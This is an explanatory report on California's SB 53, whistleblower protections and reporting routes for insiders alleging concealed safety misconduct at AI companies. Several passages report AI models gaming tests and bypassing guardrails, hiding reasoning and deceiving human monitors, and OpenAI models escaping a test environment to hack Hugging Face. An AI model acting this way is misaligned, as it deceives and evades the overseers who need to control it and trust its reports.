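# Insider reports of concealed safety misconduct at AI companies: where they go, what second-hand evidence is worth, and who has legal standing

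## What an insider report alleges and what can be done with it

An insider report is an allegation of wrongdoing from someone who learned of it through present or past work at or for the company. It may concern anything from unpaid wages to fraud. At companies that build advanced AI models, the reports that bear on public safety are those of concealed safety misconduct. They allege that the company hid or misstated a safety failure, a breach of a safety rule or a risk, and that doing so broke a law or the company's own policy. Outsiders have few other ways to learn of such misconduct, because the companies run many of the safety tests on their own models and largely choose what to publish about them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, makes a similar point in explaining the need for the law. It states that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and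 sufficient" and lists whistleblower protections among the "key instruments" for improving it.

### Misconduct, danger and culture

An allegation of concealed misconduct is a claim about a past act: people at the company knew one thing, the company told the public or a regulator something else or nothing, and some rule forbade that. Records can confirm or refute it. Employees of AI companies complained often and loudly in the autumn of 2026, but their best-known complaints were not allegations of this kind. A warning about danger is mostly a claim about the future, and it can be correct even if the company has obeyed every rule. Criticism of a company's culture concerns what the company rewards and how fast it works. A bad culture may well make concealment more likely, but it is not itself concealment.

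David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, criticizes its culture in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay the Atlantic published on October 3, 2026. According to Reuters' *Time for trial and error is over*, he helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling severe AI risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. Few people would have been better placed to know of a doctored safety report, but he alleges none in the passages that the press quoted. He criticizes "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and wants precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. He seems to regard the legal question as secondary, writing in a passage quoted in Financial Express' *Not nearly careful enough* that "we need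 to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. An investigator might reasonably want to interview Robinson, but the quoted passages contain no particular statement by OpenAI that anyone could check against a record.

The news site Axios reported on November 24, 2026, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic doubt the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* gives the two main worries. The first is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for passing tests, can teach them to game the tests and bypass their guardrails. The second is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, with the most advanced ones reportedly producing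 deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. The concealment described here is in the models' outputs, which mislead the companies' own staff. In these accounts, nobody accuses either company of hiding a result from the public or a regulator. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, but that is a prediction about motives. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that the public deserves "to hear directly from these employees", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Hearing from them would be one way to find out whether any of them also knows of a broken rule.

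Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is harder to classify. Coxon, a researcher, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is a warning. But he added in the same post, which appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and voice fear in private. This comes close to alleging that companies mislead the public about risk, but the passage names no speaker or statement. Anthropic itself later put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, according to Financial Express, so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding that fear.

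### What turns concealment into a legal wrong

Keeping quiet about a failed test is illegal only if the company has a duty to disclose it or a duty not to mislead. SB 53 created several such duties. Its main provisions took effect on January 1, 2026, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notes.

SB 53's duties fall on frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties that matter for concealment apply only to *large* frontier developers, which also had, together with their affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53 doesn't name the developers it covers. In January 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026),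 a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluator METR, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI "and others" as developers under the California and European rules. This was the researchers' own reading, but a developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold stays above it, so only the revenue test could exempt any of them. The thresholds may also change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

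SB 53's central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage.

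The California Legislature used this term to define the duties that a concealing company would break. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies and how it reviews their adequacy before deciding to deploy a model. It must also comply with that framework, so a breach of company policy that might otherwise be an internal matter becomes a violation of state law. The company may rewrite the policy, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When an employee sees colleagues ignore a safety rule, the company may therefore have just changed that rule and not yet announced it.

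When it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It may redact what it needs to for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. It must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or its compliance with its own framework. Statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. An honest mistake that resulted from carelessness would seem not to qualify, because it would not be reasonable.

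The remaining duty is to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it works), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
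- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

This list is narrower than it first appears. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Such a breakout, if it injures nobody and causes no damage on a catastrophic scale, falls under the reporting duty only if it fits the last description. This matters because AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only once independent researchers had found them,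 according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Lateness alone breaks this duty only when the event was on the list, though late disclosure looks like concealment and perhaps sometimes is. The same description shows how a warning could become an allegation. If one of Axios's sources had seen a model deceive its monitors in ordinary internal use, in a way that met the statute's standard for increased risk, and knew that the company had let the 15 days pass without reporting it, that person would have an insider report to make.

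General law can also apply to misleading statements about safety. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive and that its "misrepresentations" had obscured the extent of its violations, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI says it has been open about the problem and has published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither is specific to AI, and no court has yet ruled on them.

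The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that deploy a model in the EU after training it with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of a Code of Practice that spells out these duties. Signatories agree to assess and manage risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Meta declined to sign and, as Kodama and Chen explain, must show by other means that it complies.

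### An invented case

This invented case involves a woman who used to evaluate models at a large frontier developer in California. An ex-colleague who still works there tells her that a safeguard failed a test before the company released its latest model, and that the company left the failure out of its published risk report. She has one message from him saying this, but she has no documents and did not see the test.

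What she has is, in form, an allegation of concealed misconduct. It names an act, a publication and a rough time, which is more than Robinson's quoted criticisms offer an investigator, although Robinson was describing a workplace he had seen for himself. But for the omission to count as a false or misleading statement under SB 53, several further things would have to be true:

1. The test formed part of an assessment of catastrophic risk. A safeguard against rude language could fail, and the company could stay silent about it, without touching the statute.
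2. The failure was material. If engineers repaired the safeguard and it passed a second test before release, a summary that mentioned only the second test might mislead nobody.
3. The company did not lawfully redact the result. A redaction should normally leave a trace in the published report, so anyone can look for one.
4. The company cannot show that it wrote the report in good faith and that the wording was reasonable.

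The good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements. The duty to publish a summary of the assessment results has no such exception, so the company might be in breach even if the omission was an accident, though it is arguable how much detail a "summary" must contain. The ex-colleague's message doesn't settle these questions, but the test logs and the drafts of the risk report, which the company holds, probably would.

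### Routing, hearsay and standing

What becomes of her allegation depends on three questions. One is routing, or who should receive it. She might try an internal channel, a route for reports that the company runs or pays for, if it is open to former staff. Or she might go to an investigating authority, a public body that can receive reports and has the legal power to look into them. Sometimes an authority asks for information. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office has invited "anyone with information relevant to this case" to get in touch about the OpenAI suit.

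All of her evidence is second-hand information, meaning anything a reporter heard from others or inferred rather than saw or did. Hearsay is a narrower legal term for a statement made outside the hearing and offered in court to prove that its content is true. The message would be hearsay if she produced it at a trial to prove that the safeguard failed, but it could still be a good lead if she showed it to an investigator to explain why the test logs are worth requesting.

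Standing can mean protection from retaliation or the right to sue. A protected reporter is someone the law shields from retaliation for making a particular report to a particular recipient. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Her ex-colleague may well be one, but her own status is less clear now that she has left. Standing to sue is the right to bring a particular claim in court, and a person can be protected without having it. Even if her allegation is well founded, she could not sue the company for SB 53's civil penalties, because only the attorney general can.

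The evidence she needs also depends on what she wants the recipient to do. An investigator needs only a reason to look, and a search that finds nothing takes up little more than staff time. Reopening a decision means reconsidering a closed matter, such as the approval of a release or a finished inquiry, because new evidence has appeared or someone obtained the decision by deception. Other people have usually relied on the decision by then, so whoever reopens it will want a substantiated allegation, one that an investigation has found the evidence to support. An interim hold, which temporarily stops a release or other step while someone checks the allegation, needs an amount of evidence somewhere between the two. In the invented case the model is already on the market, and one message from an ex-colleague is a weak basis for withdrawing it, though it may be enough to justify asking to see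 the test logs. If the logs confirm what he told her, they would replace his message as the ground for reconsidering the release.

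## Who is protected when reporting, and what secrecy agreements cannot forbid

In the invented case, the ex-colleague still works at the company, so he can report the omitted test result to California's attorney general, and the company may not lawfully punish him for it. The woman he told has left the company, and California's statutes don't clearly protect her if she takes the same allegation to the same office.

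No single American law protects everyone who reports wrongdoing at a private company. What reporters can count on depends on their job, where they work, what they report and who receives it. Five sets of rules matter most at AI companies:

- Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law.
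- Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added to the same code, gives covered employees of frontier developers extra protection, including for reports of some dangers that break no law.
- Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects reports of illegal conduct and also of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".
- The EU's Whistleblower Directive obliges member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act.
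- Measure 8.3 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commits the companies that signed it to a "healthy risk culture", one sign of which is that they do not retaliate.

| Reporter | California 1102.5 | California 1107.1 | New York 740 | EU directive | Measure 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current employee | Yes, for violations of law | Only if covered | Yes, for violations and dangers | Yes, for breaches of EU law | Yes, for systemic risks |
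| Covered employee | Yes, for violations of law | Yes, for violations of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers | As any employee | As any worker | As any worker |
| Former employee | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes | Yes, for what they learned through the job | Unclear |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Normally no | Normally no | Individual contractors, yes | Yes, including contractors' staff | Perhaps |
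| Friend or relative who was told | No, but a relative on the same payroll has some protection | No | No | Only against retaliation at work for someone else's report | No |

### From employees to friends

SB 53 defines "covered employee" narrowly, but it also expanded protection for ordinary employees. Section 1102.5 protects reports of any violation of law, so it now protects staff who report a breach of any duty SB 53 created. Before SB 53, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the legal think tank LawAI, employees had no protection for telling the authorities that a company had misdescribed its own safety framework. Now an accountant who learned that the risk report left out a failed test would be protected in telling the attorney general. If the accountant only thought the model was dangerous and knew of no broken rule, they would be protected in New York but not in California.

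Under section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces in full, covered employees can report a developer's activities if they have reasonable cause to believe that those activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The list includes no other state agency, so a covered employee who went to the Office of Emergency Services, for example, with a warning about danger alone would have a weaker claim to protection.

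It is unclear how many people this category includes. LawAI explains that a broad reading could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, since theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrower reading might cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. It is also unclear which companies section 1107.1 binds. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, while Kodama and Chen's guide from the same month also named Google and Anthropic. Newer and larger models have probably narrowed that disagreement, but an employee outside the training team may still not know how much computing power the employer used.

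New York's law is the clearest about former employees, because its definition of "employee" expressly includes them. The EU directive covers them too, but Article 4 refers to information acquired in a working relationship that has since ended. The woman in the invented case heard about the test after she left, so a court might or might not accept that she learned of it, in a loose sense, through her old job. California's sections refer to an "employee" or "covered employee" and leave the courts to decide whether that includes someone who reports after leaving.

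California gives weaker protection to contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. Some may legally be employees even if their contracts say otherwise. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company can show, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business, which would be an odd claim for an AI developer to make about testing its own models. Staff of a separate evaluation firm would find it harder to argue that they are the developer's employees. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that legislators removed protection for such firms from the bill at the last minute. A company can therefore use a nondisclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator, or even to the company's own board. The EU directive doesn't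 have this gap, because Article 4 covers the self-employed and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers.

None of these laws protects an employee's friend who hears about misconduct and reports it, though the friend has no job at the company to lose. Relatives have slightly more protection. LawAI criticizes SB 53 for ignoring them, since both spouses often work in AI in the Bay Area and a company might retaliate against a reporter by harming their spouse's career. Section 1102.5 forbids employers to retaliate against an employee because a family member made a report, but this only helps couples who work for the same employer. The EU directive goes further and protects relatives and colleagues who could suffer at work because of someone else's report.

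Unlike the American laws, the directive also protects some people who go public. Article 15 protects a person who first reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time. It also protects a person who goes public at once if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an authority would probably retaliate, collude or let someone destroy the evidence. California has no comparable protection for an employee who posts the allegation on X. But member states implement the directive through their own laws, so it is most useful to staff in places like Dublin and Paris, and much less certain to help someone dismissed in San Francisco.

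Measure 8.3 is even weaker. If a company that has signed the code demotes or sues a worker for telling the authorities about a systemic risk, the European AI Office has a reason to doubt the company's compliance, but the measure gives the worker no claim to bring in court.

### Retaliation against someone who has left

A company can still retaliate against a former employee by cancelling shares they have earned, warning prospective employers not to hire them or suing them for breach of confidence. New York's definition of retaliation expressly includes acts that would damage a former employee's current or future employment.

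California's rules have more gaps. Section 1102.5 forbids a new employer to punish someone for a protected report made in an earlier job. Section 1050 of the Labor Code makes it a crime to use misrepresentation to keep a former employee out of work, but it doesn't cover a true and damaging remark to a recruiter. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), a case under federal discrimination law, the US Supreme Court read "employees" to include former ones, so a dismissed man could sue over a bad reference that he blamed on his earlier discrimination complaint. A California court could read section 1102.5 the same way, but that precedent doesn't oblige it to. The woman in the invented case would do well to see a lawyer before she reports, particularly if she still holds shares in the company.

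### Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

A company that wants to punish a reporter rarely puts that in writing, and the employee usually has little access to what the managers wrote to each other. Section 1107.1(g) reduces this problem by dividing the burden of proof. Suppose that the ex-colleague is a covered employee, reports the failed test to the attorney general and loses his job a month later in a round of cuts. The case would run as follows:

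1. He shows that he made a report the section protects and that the company then acted against him.
2. He shows by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in his dismissal. It need not have been the main reason. Close timing or an irritated email from a manager could be enough.
3. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It needs clear and convincing evidence, which is a considerably higher standard than the one he had to meet.

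The company would probably win at the last step if it had put his name on the list before he reported, and probably lose if it drew up the list afterwards and cannot explain why he is on it. The same test applies to employees who sue under section 1102.5. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that they don't have to prove the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

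How much this helps depends on whether the original complaint was of a protected kind. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, conclude that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. That seems a little too pessimistic about the burden of proof. If California's test applied, the timing might well be enough to show that her objections contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her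 over the discrimination complaint alone. She would have more difficulty with the earlier step of showing that she had reported a violation of law, because a concern about the safety of children using a chatbot is not a warning of catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

The fine for retaliation is small. California's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, while breaches of SB 53's other duties can bring fines of up to $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a stronger deterrent, because it can bring damages and, under section 1107.1, legal fees.

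The section also lets covered employees ask for an injunction, a court order that could, for example, put them back in their job while the case continues. They need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other covered employees from speaking up, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. For an employee whose shares in an AI company vest monthly, such an order may be worth far more than the fine.

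### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is an example of such a claim. Kim joined in 2024 as one of the company's first engineers and later led the tooling for post-training research, which refines a model after its main training run. He sued in a California state court in June 2026, and Financial Express summarized his complaint.

Kim alleges that he repeatedly told executives that releasing the chatbot Grok without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction. He says that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's directives to set up safety processes and once told him that "AI will kill us all anyway". He also accuses Ba of misrepresenting metrics to avoid an audit that EU rules required for Grok Code 1. Kim was due to present his safety findings to the team in mid-September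 2025 but, by his account, Ba called him in and dismissed him before he could.

SB 53's special protections took effect more than three months after Kim lost his job, so they don't cover him. As head of research tooling, he may not have been a covered employee anyway. He has to rely on older California whistleblower law. Section 1102.5 protects complaints to a superior, so it shouldn't matter that he apparently didn't go to an outside authority. If he was dismissed just before the presentation, as he describes, the timing is good evidence that his complaints were a contributing factor.

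xAI could most strongly challenge the content of those complaints. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law. A warning that Grok would discriminate might qualify if Kim reasonably believed that the company was breaking an anti-discrimination statute, but a warning that Grok might help someone build a weapon is mainly about danger. The allegation about the audit is the most specific and the closest to concealed misconduct, but Kim says Ba tried to evade European rules, and section 1102.5 does not mention foreign law. New York's danger standard would have suited much of Kim's case better.

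Kim wants compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke California's whistleblower laws. When Financial Express reported the suit, neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented, and no court had tested Kim's allegations. Ba had left xAI in February 2026.

### Too few people and too few dangers

Critics of SB 53 object to its limits on who may report a danger and which dangers count. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, but that amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed most of them. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties. The newspaper also found that SB 53 protected fewer workers, in narrower circumstances, than federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways.

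LawAI notes that the definition of a covered danger excludes a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths, and even a risk of several hundred if the deaths came from separate incidents. The definition also excludes a large cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out. A covered employee needs only good faith to use the company's anonymous internal channel, but if the company finds out who sent the report, the employee is protected only if they had reasonable cause to believe the allegation.

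Section 1107.1 protects warnings made before any harm occurs, and it requires reasonable cause, not proof. Any employee can also report a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The invented case would qualify if the omission was illegal, even though the failed safeguard has hurt nobody. Some criticism of these protections therefore goes too far. The Public Press writes that most protection begins only after someone has died or been injured, and quotes Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, who thinks an employee would need "a crystal ball" to predict a catastrophe.

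Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls it a "bold new step" because it protects reports about safety practices that may be legal. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defends its narrow scope as a compromise. He told the Public Press that if too many people could claim protection, more would abuse it, and that the companies reasonably feared for their trade secrets and feared being drawn into public disputes. LawAI also sees some merit in the restriction because people in safety roles are likely to make better-informed reports.

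The trade secrets argument is the weaker part of this defence. SB 53 protects reports to superiors and public authorities, not to newspapers or competitors, so protecting more people would not have given anyone a new right to publish. The worry about numbers is more reasonable, because an office with few AI specialists could struggle to handle many vague warnings. But that would be a reason to require specific reports, which the statute already does. It is hardly a reason to give a contractor who runs the dangerous-capability tests less protection than an employee who reads the results.

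### Listed companies and shareholder fraud

Employees of publicly traded companies have an additional federal protection. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids these companies to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other federal frauds or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. It applies to AI developers such as Alphabet and Meta, and to others once they register shares for public trading. xAI was privately held when it dismissed Kim, so the act probably does not protect him, even though SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was about to register shares when he sued.

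The act does not mention safety, and a failed test is not in itself a fraud on shareholders. But it could become part of one if the company told investors that its safeguards had passed every test, and if the truth would have affected the value of their shares. This is plausible for a company whose revenue depends on releasing its next model. So if the ex-colleague's employer is listed, he might frame his report both as one about a false statement on catastrophic risk under SB 53 and as one about a misleading statement to investors.

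Sarbanes-Oxley protects covered employees who report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a superior. If the company retaliates, the employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can move the case to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and back pay, and the company cannot force the dispute into private arbitration. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended protection to employees of a listed company's private contractors, which could help an outside evaluator whose own firm dismisses them. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), it held that an employee does not have to prove retaliatory intent.

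### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill before Congress would fill many of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or a superior or colleague with authority to act. It would not protect disclosures to the press.

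The bill would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and reports of an "AI violation". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the phrase "substantial and specific danger" has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have not required an imminent catastrophe before an employee may speak. The standard sets no minimum number of deaths. But the violation is the company's poor response to the danger, so an employee who knew of a serious risk that managers were handling properly might have nothing to report.

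The bill's remedies are stronger than California's in some respects. A reporter could complain to the Department of Labor, seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days, and recover twice the lost pay. The bill would prohibit blacklisting and expressly cover discrimination after employment ends. No contract could waive these rights or force the reporter into arbitration first.

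The bill would clearly cover the woman in the invented case, but it might not cover her allegation, because the company's omission breaks California law and the bill's definition requires a breach of *federal* law. She would have to argue instead that releasing a model after a safeguard failed was a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, which depends on what the safeguard was for. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) says the bill "only fulfils its potential if we have meaningful AI laws", and urges Congress not to override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would create federal duties by requiring the largest developers to publish safety information and report incidents. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier safety laws would be "federalized" under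 the original package. If both the whistleblower bill and the FRONTIER Act passed, hiding a failed test could become an AI violation in its own right.

Neither had passed by early December 2026. The U.S. Senate referred Grassley's bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and Grassley's office publicized a letter of support from 22 groups to the committee's chairman. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

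Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. But a vote to open debate on the Senate's version failed 50–46 on July 14, for reasons unrelated to AI, and MeriTalk reported in early November that the Senate had still not begun debating it. The amendment's best remaining chance was for negotiators from the two chambers to put it in the final text. In early December, Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that they might release the text within days, after agreeing to add export controls on AI chips. It was not yet clear whether the text would include the whistleblower protections.

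### OpenAI's exit agreements

The agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign did much to prompt the campaign for such a law. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left the company and refused to promise never to disparage it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing. He had already earned this pay, which made the threat to it so effective. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate hearing that anyone who refused to sign "would lose all the equity" they had, and that the agreement also forbade them to reveal having signed it.

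In May 2024, after the press described the agreements, OpenAI released most former employees from their promises. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risk, create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

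In a July 2024 letter to the SEC, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. A staff agreement can be unfair without breaking SEC rules. A lifelong ban on public criticism could be harsh and still leave employees free to talk to the SEC, but a requirement to get the company's consent first would take away that freedom.

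### What a contract can no longer forbid

SB 53 now bars frontier developers from making or enforcing any contract or policy that stops covered employees from taking a protected report to a protected recipient. Because the ban covers enforcement, a company cannot use an agreement from before 2026 to block such a report. It also may not enter into a new contract that prevents covered employees from making the reports section 1102.5 protects. For other employees, section 1102.5 itself forbids employers from adopting rules against reporting violations of law to the authorities.

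A separate California law, section 12964.5 of the Government Code, prohibits exit agreements that stop a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, which it defines to include any conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. This might protect some public statements as well as reports to an authority. But legislators were mainly thinking of harassment and discrimination, and it would be rash to rely on the law for a disclosure about a model's test results without a lawyer's advice.

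SEC Rule 21F-17, which applies nationwide, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It covers private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

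Federal trade-secret law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) gives immunity to any individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers trade secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal. Contractors, former employees and friends can use this immunity, although retaliation laws mostly do not cover them. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, the public or former colleagues, and it protects only against trade-secret claims. An outside evaluator who relied on it could still lose the contract and be sued for breaching it.

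The rules mainly protect reporting to the authorities. Companies can still lawfully keep much secret, including model designs, unreleased products and most test results. They can also ask departing staff in California not to criticize them in public, except where the limited protection for speaking about unlawful acts applies.

### Keeping documents

Taking documents is the riskiest thing that most reporters do. The trade-secret immunity in section 1833(b) protects disclosure but expressly does not excuse unlawful access to material. The immunity also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed files and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case, because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether he had taken the files solely to report a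 violation.

The amount of material a whistleblower takes also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a federal appeals court that covers California upheld a company's contract claim against a whistleblower who had copied almost eleven gigabytes of its data. The judges left open whether public policy might excuse someone who took only what was reasonably necessary for a report, but they thought she had copied far too much, and too indiscriminately, to qualify. The EU directive goes further, protecting reporters from liability for obtaining the information they report unless the way they obtained it was itself a crime.

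An employee is therefore often better off writing down the names of the relevant records, where the company keeps them and who has seen them, and letting an authority demand the originals. Even these notes may contain confidential information, so the employee should share them only with a lawyer or an official.

The woman in the invented case has a small advantage here because she took nothing from the company. Her only evidence is a message someone sent her. She can probably show it in confidence to a lawyer or to the attorney general's office without losing the trade-secret immunity, but that immunity probably wouldn't cover posting it online. Her ex-colleague has more to lose. No California whistleblower law protected him when he sent the message, because a friend outside the company is not one of the protected recipients. Asking him to copy the test logs for her now would increase the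 risk to both of them. He would be safer reporting what he knows to the attorney general himself.

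## How reporting channels inside AI companies work

The ex-colleague in the invented case could also report the omitted test result inside the company, where most reporters start. Three quarters of the award recipients in the SEC's 2021 report on its whistleblower programme had first raised the matter with their employer, according to *AI Companies*, a campaign page of the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

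The response he could expect depends on his employer and on how he words the report. OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct but gives "AI safety concerns" a lighter review. Anthropic promises to investigate any reported breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, but it had not published its rules for handling other violations when AIWI reviewed them in December 2025. Neither company clearly opens its channel to former employees in California, such as the woman he told.

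### What California requires of a channel

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to run a process through which covered employees can report anonymously that the company has broken the act or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and response. Anonymous reporters must get these updates too, so the company needs a system that carries messages both ways. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. It must also give covered employees clear notice of their rights, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for corporate lawyers.

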